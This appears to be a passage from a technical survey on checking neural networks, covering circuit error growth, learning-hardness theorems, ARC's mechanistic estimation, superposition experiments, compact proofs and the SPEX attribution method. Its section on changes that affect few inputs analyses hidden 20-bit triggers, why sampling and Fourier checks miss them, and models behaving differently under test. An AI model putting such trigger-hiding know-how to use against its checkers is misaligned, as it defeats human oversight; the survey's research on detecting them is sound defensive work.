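The factor of 1.5 also describes how errors spread. Flipping one input of a majority gate changes its output only if the other two inputs disagree, which happens half the time. If each of the three inputs is wrong with a small probability η, the output is wrong with probability about 3 × η/2 = 1.5η. Over ten levels, a small error rate grows by a factor of about 58.

This is a first-order estimate, because two errors at the same gate can cancel. If errors are independent, η becomes exactly 1.5η − 1.5η² + η³ at each level. An error rate of 0.1% in the input bits then grows to 5.2% at the output, and a rate of 1% grows to 26%.

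A checker who replaces every gate with an approximate description adds errors at each level. If each description is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, and the errors are independent, the output is wrong on about 113ε of inputs. Descriptions that are 99.99% accurate would then give an output error of about 1.1%. Errors can also accumulate this way when researchers replace several layers of a language model with sparse approximations.

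Depth can also reduce errors. If the three inputs to a majority gate are noisy copies of the same bit, the gate corrects any single error, so an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. Errors grow in the example because the inputs are unrelated.

### Checking gate by gate

The nested majority has no short Fourier expansion, but it has a short description as a circuit of 29,524 identical gates with three inputs each. A checker who sees the intermediate values can test the gates separately, without needing the expansion of the output.

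A gate with three inputs has eight possible input patterns. On random inputs, each pattern occurs at each gate with probability 1/8. The probability that any pattern is missing at any gate after N inputs is at most 29,524 × 8 × (7/8)ᴺ, which falls below 1% at N = 128. So 128 random inputs are enough to confirm the entire circuit, compared with 44 million to estimate one coefficient from outputs alone. If every gate is correct, the circuit is also correct on every possible input, including rare ones.

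This argument assumes that the checker knows how the gates are connected and that each gate depends only on its three inputs. A neuron in a trained network may take thousands of real-valued inputs, and no sample covers all their combinations. The method therefore depends on someone having already divided the network into small parts with few inputs.

Intermediate values also make learning easier. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a single threshold neuron that runs repeatedly, appending each output to its next input. Such a neuron can simulate any polynomial-time computation in a polynomial number of steps. If one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient learner can predict the final answer from examples that include only the starting input and that answer. But if the examples include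 every step, each step is a labeled example for the same neuron, and linear programming can find weights that fit them all.

Intermediate values are useful only if the checker knows which gate each one comes from. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives an example with a layer of hidden gates, at most one of which is active on any input. The output is 1 if a hidden gate is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose the records come from many unlabeled versions of the circuit that differ only in the order of the hidden gates. When the output is 1, the active gate appears at a random position, and when it is 0, no gate is active. The learner could have generated these records from the output alone, so they add no information. The paper leaves open whether mixing just two versions can hide as much information.

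### How the degree bound grows with depth

A checker without intermediate values has to rely on bounds for the whole function. The best-known ones concern circuits of AND and OR gates with any number of inputs per gate. *On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011) quotes the theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which is the basis for using the low-degree algorithm on such circuits. For a circuit of depth d and size M, the weight on characters of degree above t is at most

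2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

To make this smaller than ε, the degree t has to be at least (20·log₂(2M/ε))^d. The depth is in the exponent.

A later bound by Tal reduces the exponent by one. *Learning AC^0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026) states that, by this bound, a degree of order log^(d−1)(2s)·log(2/ε) is enough for a circuit of size s, with a constant that depends on d. The table shows both degrees for 1,000 gates and ε = 1%, with Tal's constant set to 1.

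| Depth | Linial, Mansour and Nisan | Tal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 124,000 | 84 |
| 3 | 44 million | 920 |
| 4 | 15 billion | 10,100 |

Each extra layer multiplies the degree in Tal's bound by about 11. On 1,000 input bits, the bound is useless by depth 4, because no character can contain more than 1,000 bits. Even a degree of 84 is far too high for an algorithm that lists every character up to that degree.

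The upper bound on average sensitivity rises with depth in a similar way. According to *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015), the average number of single-bit flips that change the output is at most (O(log S))^(d−1) for a circuit of size S and depth d. The nested majority has 20 layers of AND and OR gates, because each majority of three is an OR of three ANDs, but its average sensitivity is only 58, well below this bound.

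The number of samples can be much smaller than the running time. *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) proves that, for circuits of fixed depth and size, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the input length. But the bound still has depth in an exponent, and the computation remains slow. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning these circuits takes quasi-polynomial time, even with a faster algorithm than the low-degree one.

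### Two or more hidden layers

For neural networks, the known results change between one hidden layer and two. In the usual model, the inputs are Gaussian and the labels have no noise. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, note that all known efficient algorithms for this setting handle only one hidden layer, and then only with further assumptions. They prove three results about deeper ReLU networks of polynomial size:

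- With two hidden layers, any learner that works from averages needs more than polynomially many of them, or needs them to extreme precision. This result does not depend on an unproven assumption.

- With two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can learn from random examples if learning with rounding is hard.

- At some constant depth, no efficient algorithm can learn the network even if it can query any real-valued input, assuming that either of two standard cryptographic problems is hard.

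The proof of the first two results starts with functions of bits that are known to be hard to learn, such as parities, and converts them to functions of real numbers. Neurons approximate the sign of each Gaussian input with a steep but continuous function. This approximation fails for inputs close to zero, so other neurons detect these cases and set the output to zero. The original function needs one hidden layer, and the conversion adds another.

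The third result, which matters most for a checker with query access, uses pseudorandom functions. These depend on a short secret key, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random functions by their outputs. The weights of a network that computes such a function describe it compactly, but a checker who sees only the outputs cannot predict it. By contrast, an efficient query algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues leave open the smallest depth at which queries stop being enough.

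These theorems don't show that every deep network is hard to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about a similar result, in which the hard examples are encrypted random messages rather than data from an ordinary task. Networks of any depth without bias terms can be learned in time polynomial in the number of inputs if the network's size and the error are fixed, although the time can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Learning one hidden layer is easier in some cases when the labels contain no noise, but *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is hard when they contain a little random noise.

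### Changes that affect few inputs

Random testing can miss a fault even in a shallow network. Suppose someone modifies a ±1-valued function f so that its output flips whenever 20 specific bits have specific values. Like the 20-bit AND discussed earlier, this trigger occurs on about one input in a million, so a checker needs about 3.1 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The change is even harder to detect in the Fourier expansion. Each coefficient is an average of f(x)χ_S(x), and the change affects only a fraction 2⁻²⁰ of the terms, each by 2, so no coefficient can move by more than 2⁻¹⁹, whatever f is. Measuring one coefficient to within half that amount, with 95% confidence, would take about 8 trillion samples. Any method that discards small coefficients treats the modified function and the original as the same.

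Query access helps surprisingly little. Suppose the checker knows f but not which 20 bits form the trigger or what values they need, and all choices are equally likely. Any input the checker picks satisfies exactly one in 2²⁰ of the possible triggers. Until a query sets off the trigger, every answer agrees with f, so adapting later queries to earlier answers doesn't help. The probability of setting off the trigger within N queries is therefore at most N/2²⁰, and a 95% chance takes at least 996,000 queries with any strategy. Each additional trigger bit doubles this number.

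Whether about one in a million is rare enough depends on how people use the network. If requests to a service set off the trigger at this rate, 100 million requests a day would set it off about 95 times. An attacker who knows the trigger can set it off every time. A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. This possibility is related to deceptive alignment, which the Alignment Research Center, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, hopes to catch even when behavior looks benign on every training input.

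### Estimating averages from the weights

A checker who has a network's weights can use them to estimate an average instead of sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, is developing methods that do this without running the network on any input. ARC aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output even if it is too rare to appear in a sample.

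Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with an output that counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, so the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing this directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but a few million are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability.

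The estimate in this example is only as reliable as the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If one condition causes the other two, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network M with weights θ and two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For every type of network, the principle claims, there is an estimator that satisfies the following conditions for all weights, given a suitable explanation of how the network works:

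1. The explanation is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor.

2. For any tolerance ε, the estimator takes no more time than running the network about 1/ε² times.

3. Its squared error in estimating the average of M(c, x) over x, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output. This is the error of a sample of 1/ε² inputs.

4. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the average from the structure of the network.

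The context is there to stop the explanation from simply stating the answer. The fourth condition has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example. If a mechanistic estimator's only information about a network is that its output is 1 on 100 inputs, it may not assume that the other outputs are also 1. A sampling method would make this inference.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because some functions have no structure that a method could use to do better. Suppose 10 bits determine an output through a table of 1,024 entries, each set by a coin flip. A method that has time to look up only 512 entries can't do much better than sampling. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

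An explanation does not need to be readable by humans, and the estimator does not need to verify it. ARC argues that this is acceptable because an algorithm can build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as training itself. A checker who gets the explanation from an untrusted developer would need to verify it. *Competing with sampling* suggests that making explanations verifiable would multiply the time required by the length of the weights, which is about a billion for a model with a billion parameters.

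### Results for wide random networks

ARC's main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs and n neurons in every layer. Its method, cumulant propagation, approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian.

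The method works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track, and start with those of the input distribution. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are zero.

2. At each matrix of weights, calculate the new cumulants directly from the old ones.

3. At each layer of neurons, approximate the effect of the activation function with a truncated series of Hermite polynomials, which play a similar role for Gaussian inputs to that of characters for bits.

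4. At the end, report the estimated mean of the output.

For example, if the weighted sum entering a ReLU has mean 0 and variance 1 and is close to Gaussian, the neuron's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The next layer's calculation starts from these values.

The error of the simplest version of this method stops improving with width because of the variances. In a wide network, the covariance of two different neurons is usually about 1/√n, so leaving out its higher powers adds little error. A neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, and neither does the error from truncating it. Wu and colleagues therefore handle the variance terms separately.

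For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the best version of the new method provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of n. However, the theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², and the error is averaged over random choices of weights. Sampling's guarantee holds for each individual network, including one designed by an adversary.

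In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the unoptimized code often took longer to run than sampling.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer's ReLU with a function that equals 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated how often the result was 1. Using about as much computation as it takes to run the network on 5,695 samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, while that many samples would usually contain no such event.

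That probability is close to the frequency of the 20-bit trigger, but the two events arise differently. In a random network, a rare large value comes from many small contributions that happen to add up, which a nearly Gaussian distribution describes well. A trigger is built in deliberately, and a Gaussian can describe it less accurately. For example, the AND of 20 bits is ReLU(t − 18)/2, where t is a sum of 20 random signs. Replacing t with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance gives an average output of about 14 in a million, 15 times the true value. A checker would still learn from the weights that the neuron is sometimes active, which it might miss with three million samples. But there is no guarantee that the estimate would be this close for a trigger spread over several layers.

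### What remains open

This method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth multiplies this bound by eight. Sampling error does not grow with depth. It is unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

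Trained networks are the most important open case. Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, much as the low-degree algorithm does for low-degree characters, but training can make particular high-order cumulants large. ARC proposes to update a record of the important ones at each training step, but describes this as much harder than the random case. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, though not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It has also launched a contest to improve its methods for random networks.

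Some evidence suggests that using a trained model's internals can help. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier work, reports that white-box methods, which have access to the internals, were more accurate than naive sampling in experiments. These results don't provide a bound that a checker could rely on for a new model.

### Do trained networks avoid the hard cases?

Training may rarely produce the functions in the hardness theorems, even though they exist. Gradient descent works mainly from averages over examples, and the first theorem of Chen, Gollakota and colleagues covers noisy gradient descent. If this kind of training cannot find a function from labeled examples, a network trained that way is unlikely to compute it. The limits on what a checker can learn therefore also restrict what a developer can train. For parities of many bits, low-degree characters give no signal,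 so training probably favors functions of lower degree.

Trained transformers often have sparse activations, and Awasthi and colleagues proved that this sparsity limits average sensitivity. But their theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and modest sensitivity at each step can multiply with depth, as it does in the nested majority.

A preference for low sensitivity would make checking easier only if it were strong. The average sensitivity of a ±1-valued function equals the average degree of its characters, weighted by their squared coefficients. If this average is 2, at least 90% of the weight is on characters of degree 20 or less. On 100 bits there are about 7 × 10²⁰ such characters, which is too many for a checker to list, although it could list all the candidates if the degree were 2 or 3. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* shows that low sensitivity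 also doesn't guarantee that a small, shallow circuit can compute a function, even approximately.

The argument from training also has exceptions. A developer can set weights by hand, or can supply intermediate steps as training data, which makes some otherwise hard functions learnable. A trigger that is rare in testing may also be common in training. If a developer includes the 20-bit trigger in 1% of the training examples, it appears there about 10,000 times as often as in a checker's random inputs.

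A preference for low average sensitivity would not discourage a network from learning the trigger either. Adding the trigger changes how the output responds to a bit flip only when the flip turns the trigger on or off, so the average sensitivity changes by at most 40/2²⁰, or about 0.00004.

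## Experiments on networks whose features are known

Theorems can't settle which functions training produces. One way to find out is to train small networks on artificial data whose features the experimenters chose in advance. They can then compare the features a method recovers with the ones they planted, which nobody can do for a language model. In this section, a feature is usually a quantity planted in the input, along with the direction the network gives it, but in the experiments on parities it is a Fourier character.

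### Storing more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained the network that most later experiments copy. Its input x lists the values of n features, most of which are zero on any one input. A matrix W compresses the list to m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to bring y close to x. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the experimenter can read all the directions from the weights. When most features are active at once, the network stores at most m of them, in perpendicular directions, and drops the rest. With sparser inputs it stores more than m, and the change is abrupt. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate phase in which the network stores more than m features but still drops others.

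Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, calculate how much the network gains by overlapping its features. They drop b and replace the ReLU with an odd power, tʳ. Each feature is active with probability p, and the gain is the reduction in squared error compared with a network that always outputs zero. Without overlap, the best possible gain is of order pm, because only m features can contribute. A linear network does no better even with overlap. With more than mʳ features, an odd power of at least 3 and suitable feature values (Gaussian ones, for example), the best gain lies between

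min(p·mʳ, m·p^(1/r)) and min(p·mʳ, m),

up to constant factors. If p is below 1/mʳ, both bounds equal p·mʳ. For m = 10 and r = 3, the network then does about as well as if it had room for 1,000 features and not 10. Directions in ten dimensions can overlap by about 0.32, but cubing turns an interference of 0.32 into 0.03 and leaves a signal of 1 unchanged. If nearly every feature is active on every input, superposition gains at most a constant factor.

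Simulations with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions agreed with the prediction for small p. For larger p the bounds are further apart, and the simulations didn't show which bound is closer to the truth. The theorem is about the best possible weights, which training may not find.

### Under-training that looked like superposition

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy network with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 features. The audit covers seven levels of sparsity, from 0 to 99% (the probability that a feature is zero), with three random seeds for each combination. For every feature it computes

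Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is column i of W. A direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others has D = 1, and two opposite directions of length 1 that share a dimension have D = 1/2 each. Bal counts a feature as dedicated if D is above 0.9 and as superposed if D is between 0.1 and 0.9.

The network has room for all 20 features, so all should be dedicated. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features were superposed at 95% sparsity, and about 82% at 99%. Bal reran these cases with 8,000 steps, and every feature became dedicated, with almost no error. At 99% sparsity a feature is active on only one input in 100, so training takes much longer to separate its direction from the others. A researcher who didn't already know the correct result could have reported superposition in a network that hadn't finished training. Rare features in a large model may be under-trained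 for the same reason.

With more features than dimensions, the dedicated features disappeared as sparsity increased. At 60% sparsity, 2% of features were dedicated when there were 40, compared with about half when there were 80 or 160. At 80% sparsity, none were. The figures for 80 and 160 features are hard to interpret because, at zero sparsity, the audit classifies all 160 features as dedicated, although 20 dimensions have room for only 20 perpendicular directions. The other 140 have probably shrunk to almost nothing. Bal points out that the formula can give such features a value of 1, but checks lengths only when D is below 0.1.

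The formula also affects the audit's most unusual result. With 160 features at 99% sparsity, D was about 0.08 for every feature, though none had been dropped. Bal calls this a third regime, "diffuse sharing". The measure of feature capacity that Shi and colleagues use has |wᵢ|⁴ in the numerator. With the reported squared length of 1.40, it gives about 0.11, close to the 0.125 each feature would have if 160 of them shared 20 dimensions equally, so the result looks like ordinary superposition in which each feature overlaps with many others.

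Knowing the true features also makes it possible to check whether a recovered feature is usable. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on a toy network with 32 features and 8 dimensions, which had dropped its 10 least important features. The better autoencoder recovered the directions of the other 22, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. But for two of them, the matching dictionary entry was never active on 500 inputs that contained the feature, even though the similarity was above 0.999. Each of these two features pointed in the opposite direction to another feature. The autoencoder had learned one entry for both, and its encoder responded only to the positive side. A monitor that relied on such an entry would miss the second feature.

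### Finding a few relevant inputs

In the toy network, each feature is a separate input. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a feature that is an interaction between inputs. The target is the parity of k of the n input bits, and a network with one hidden layer has to find those bits from a fixed set of random examples.

Edelman and colleagues prove a limit on gradient descent that combines four quantities: the number of parameters, the number of training steps, the precision of the gradients and the probability of success. The precision depends on the number of examples. Suppose that parameters × steps × examples, divided by a probability δ, is at most half the number of possible sets of k bits. Then for some parity of k bits, training learns nothing about the target with probability at least 1 − δ. This statement omits a logarithmic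 factor, and the proof allows worst-case errors in the gradients. For example, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 bits out of 100. With 10,000 parameters, 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, the chance of success on some parity is at most about 1.2%.

A developer can trade these resources against one another. Edelman and colleagues prove that a wider network can learn from fewer examples if each hidden neuron starts with only a few nonzero weights. The table gives the leading terms of their formulas for 3 relevant bits out of 100, without constants.

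| Nonzero starting weights per neuron | Hidden neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 28,000 |

A wider network tries more random sets of connections in parallel. About one in 1,350 neurons with 10 random connections is connected to all three relevant bits. Such a neuron has only seven irrelevant inputs, so it needs fewer examples to learn which inputs are relevant.

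Larger networks also succeeded with fewer examples in the experiments, which used 50 training runs for each combination of width and dataset size. In some runs, the network fitted its training examples long before it could predict new ones. Wide networks with sparse starting weights also did better on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, and sometimes outperformed tuned random forests.

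Gradient descent can therefore find a few relevant inputs without being told how many there are or where to look, but it needs more examples than an exhaustive search. A program that tries all 161,700 sets of three bits needs only 24 noiseless examples to find the right one with 99% confidence. The amount of training needed also rises steeply with k. These results make it plausible that trained networks contain interactions of two or three inputs, but less plausible that they contain interactions of ten, unless simpler patterns in the data help training find them.

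### When learning sparse features does harm

Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that a network of any width needs on the order of nᵏ examples to learn a parity if its hidden weights stay close to their random starting values. Training of this kind is called lazy because the hidden features hardly change. For parities, it works much worse than learning features.

On images, by contrast, *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) found that fully connected networks generalized worse when they learned features than when they were trained lazily. When the networks learned features, their neurons concentrated on a few directions, and their outputs changed more when the images were slightly deformed.

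The explanation is that a picture's class hardly changes if the picture is stretched a little, so the target function is smooth along such deformations. A fully connected network needs neurons spread over many directions to approximate such a function. If training concentrates them on a few, the function it learns is too rough between the training examples. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues more generally that lazy training performs better when the target is smooth enough. Forcing a network to be sparse so that it is easier to check may therefore make it less accurate. The result depends on the architecture as well as the task, since a different architecture may be able to represent the same deformations with few features.

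### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. A separate circuit for each feature would need two ReLU neurons, but the network shared its neurons between features.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a larger task. Given n yes-or-no inputs, of which only a few are active at once, one layer has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses a neuron for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Their construction shares neurons:

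1. Connect each neuron to a small random set of inputs with weight 1, and subtract 1 from the sum. The neuron is then active only if at least two of its inputs are.

2. To read the AND of two inputs, average all the neurons connected to both.

3. If both inputs are active, every neuron in this average outputs at least 1. If not, a neuron is active only if it happens to be connected to enough other active inputs. Few neurons are, so the average is close to 0.

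The number of neurons needed for a fixed error ε grows only as a power of log n, divided by ε². If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √n.

These formulas describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor, (log₂n)⁸, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1 and no other constants, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as in a network with one neuron per pair.

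Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear map can read the AND of every pair of features from a wide enough layer with random weights. Reading an AND from a trained network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it, or that later layers use it.

Hänni and colleagues place error-correcting layers between the layers that compute, so that errors don't grow with depth as they did in the nested majority. A network of width m can then imitate a sparse circuit of width about m^1.5 and depth polynomial in m. The guarantee excludes a negligible fraction of inputs, so it may again not hold for rare ones. Shi and colleagues note that the supporting argument is only a proof sketch.

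A network needs to be wider to compute many outputs than to store them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Adler and Shavit, gives a lower bound for networks that must be able to compute any ordering of a given list of ANDs when their weights are changed. According to Shi and colleagues, storing N outputs takes a width of order log N if few are active at once, but computing them takes a width of at least order √(N·log N) at fixed depth and precision. Ignoring constants, a million outputs take a width of about 20 to store and about 4,500 to compute. A network built to compute only one ordering could be smaller.

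Trained networks don't necessarily use the circuits that theorists design. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Every neuron in the trained networks had a substantial weight for every input and contributed to every output, whereas most weights in the construction above are zero. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically around 0.1 and −0.25.

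This works because any two inputs divide the neurons into four groups: those that give both inputs the positive weight, those that give both the negative weight, and two mixed groups. If we ignore the other inputs and add a constant of 0.05, a neuron in the first group outputs 0.25 when both inputs are active, and neurons in the other groups output 0. When only one input is active, the first group and one mixed group output 0.15. When neither is active, every group outputs 0.05. Adding the first two groups, subtracting the mixed ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, which averaging over many neurons reduces.

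Newgas found the same kind of circuit even when there were enough neurons for each pair of inputs to have its own. With 10 or more active inputs, training began to favor worse solutions, some of which just added the two inputs. A researcher who looked for a few important connections behind each AND would find none, even though the inputs were sparse and the task was simple.

### The dispute over compressed computation

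In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a test of whether ordinary training produces computation in superposition. Their network has 50 ReLU neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computes 50 of the outputs exactly and ignores the rest has an average error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

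*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. The original network also had a connection that carried its inputs past the neurons, through a fixed random matrix and back. Because the matrix's random directions were not exactly perpendicular, this connection mixed the inputs. The task was therefore equivalent to fitting ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that adds a little of every input to every output.

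The advantage on sparse inputs disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, and also when they trained a network with M and then continued training it without M. With random matrices, the error fell as the entries of M grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose again. The 50 neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which M was strongest. These results are strong reasons to doubt the original interpretation, although Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs. A hand-built solution based only on M reproduced the pattern but not the full advantage.

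Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the connection. With squared error, the new network still handled half the features and ignored the others, but with the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim is also an author of the paper by Bhagat and colleagues.

Suppose a network can make errors of 0 and 1 on two features, or errors of 0.7 on both. The average squared error is almost the same, 0.50 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. The average fourth power is 0.50 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so training on the fourth power favors sharing neurons much more strongly than training on the square.

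Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output layer identifies a feature by its set. When they moved one feature's activations to the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size, the strongest output was always the second feature. A simplified network with the same sets but only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, compared with 28 times for ignoring half the features. The pattern of errors was nearly the same in all ten seeds and appeared with every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8.

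The two findings are compatible. The original network probably doesn't compute in superposition, and a network trained with a different loss probably does. The second network's solution is still approximate, because it makes its outputs smaller than they should be in order to limit interference between features. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, where the true value is 1. Language models are trained with neither loss, so neither finding shows how much they compute in superposition.

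### Turning an explanation into a proof

If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it works without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

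The transformers had one layer and no neurons, only attention, which determines how much each position in the sequence contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues found that the transformers attended about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and copied whatever they attended to. The order of the numbers hardly mattered.

A proof can use this explanation to cover many sequences at once. One version needs to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, such as the small effect of order. It therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, unlike an estimate from random samples.

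| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate parts for attention, copying and the direct path | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The structure within these parts as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. But all the bounds are average-case guarantees for uniformly random sequences.

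The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. In the matrix that determines attention, the strongest component carries the preference for larger numbers and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The weaker components have no pattern that anyone could explain, and similar remainders exist elsewhere in the model. In normal use, the errors from these remainders mostly cancel. For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs add up to about 0.1. But if a proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 1.

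How a proof bounds the remainders can determine whether its guarantee is useful. Without one technique for bounding them, the guarantee in the table's last row falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Another strategy's guarantee fell from 63.3% to about three correct answers in a million when it bounded the remainders more crudely. A deeper network has more remainders, and each can magnify the earlier ones. The cumulant method of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't assume the worst case, but it provides an estimate, not a proof about a particular network.

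### From planted to unknown features

Experiments with planted features show most clearly where a method fails. If an autoencoder misses a feature in a network with eight dimensions and controlled data, there is little reason to trust it more on a language model. A success is harder to generalize, because the experimenter has chosen data that suit the method. In the toy models, features are usually independent and about equally rare, and their number is known. Bal describes the audit's figures as a calibration for the easy case.

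Bal notes that absorption, where one dictionary entry takes over part of another's role, requires features arranged in a hierarchy, as "animal" and "dog" are. It therefore can't occur in an experiment with independent features.

An answer key also lists only the features that the experimenter put into the data. Bal's network dropped 10 of its 32 planted features, so the key didn't match what the network represented. By contrast, anyone can read features from the random networks of Hänni and colleagues that the networks never learned. For a language model, researchers have no answer key. They can measure how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations, or how the output changes when they alter a feature, but neither test measures how many features they have missed.

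## Measuring how few input interactions drive a model's output

Researchers can test whether a trained model's output has few large Fourier coefficients without knowing the correct answers. They can hide parts of a prompt, record how the output changes, and check whether a short Fourier expansion predicts the output for new combinations of hidden parts. A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ masked versions, each described by n bits that record which parts are visible. In this section, a feature is a Fourier character of these bits, and an interaction is a feature that involves at least two parts.

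*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that does this for prompts with more than 1,000 parts. The parts can be words, sentences or image patches, and a placeholder replaces each hidden word. The output must be a single number. For a classifier, this number is the score of one class, and for a model that writes text, it measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked prompt.

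The paper's example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign a positive effect to both "never" and "fails", but the words are positive only as a pair.

### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX measures many characters at once and then separates them. With the settings used in the experiments, it works as follows:

1. Draw eight random masks, form the 256 masks that are products of some of them, and run the model on each.

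2. Compute the 256 Fourier coefficients of the results. As in the sparsity test that Ghosh describes, each of these is the sum of the original coefficients in one bucket of characters.

3. Choose a set of parts and switch them in all 256 masks, so that visible parts become hidden and hidden parts become visible. Run the model again. The switch reverses the sign of every coefficient whose character contains an odd number of the switched parts. Repeat this with other sets.

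4. Look for buckets in which one coefficient dominates. The pattern of sign changes identifies its character.

5. Do all this for three independent sets of random masks. Subtract each coefficient found from its bucket in all three, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bucket, and return to step 4.

If 80 coefficients are large, each has a 73% chance of being the only large one in its bucket for a given set of masks, and a 98% chance of being the only large one for at least one of the three sets.

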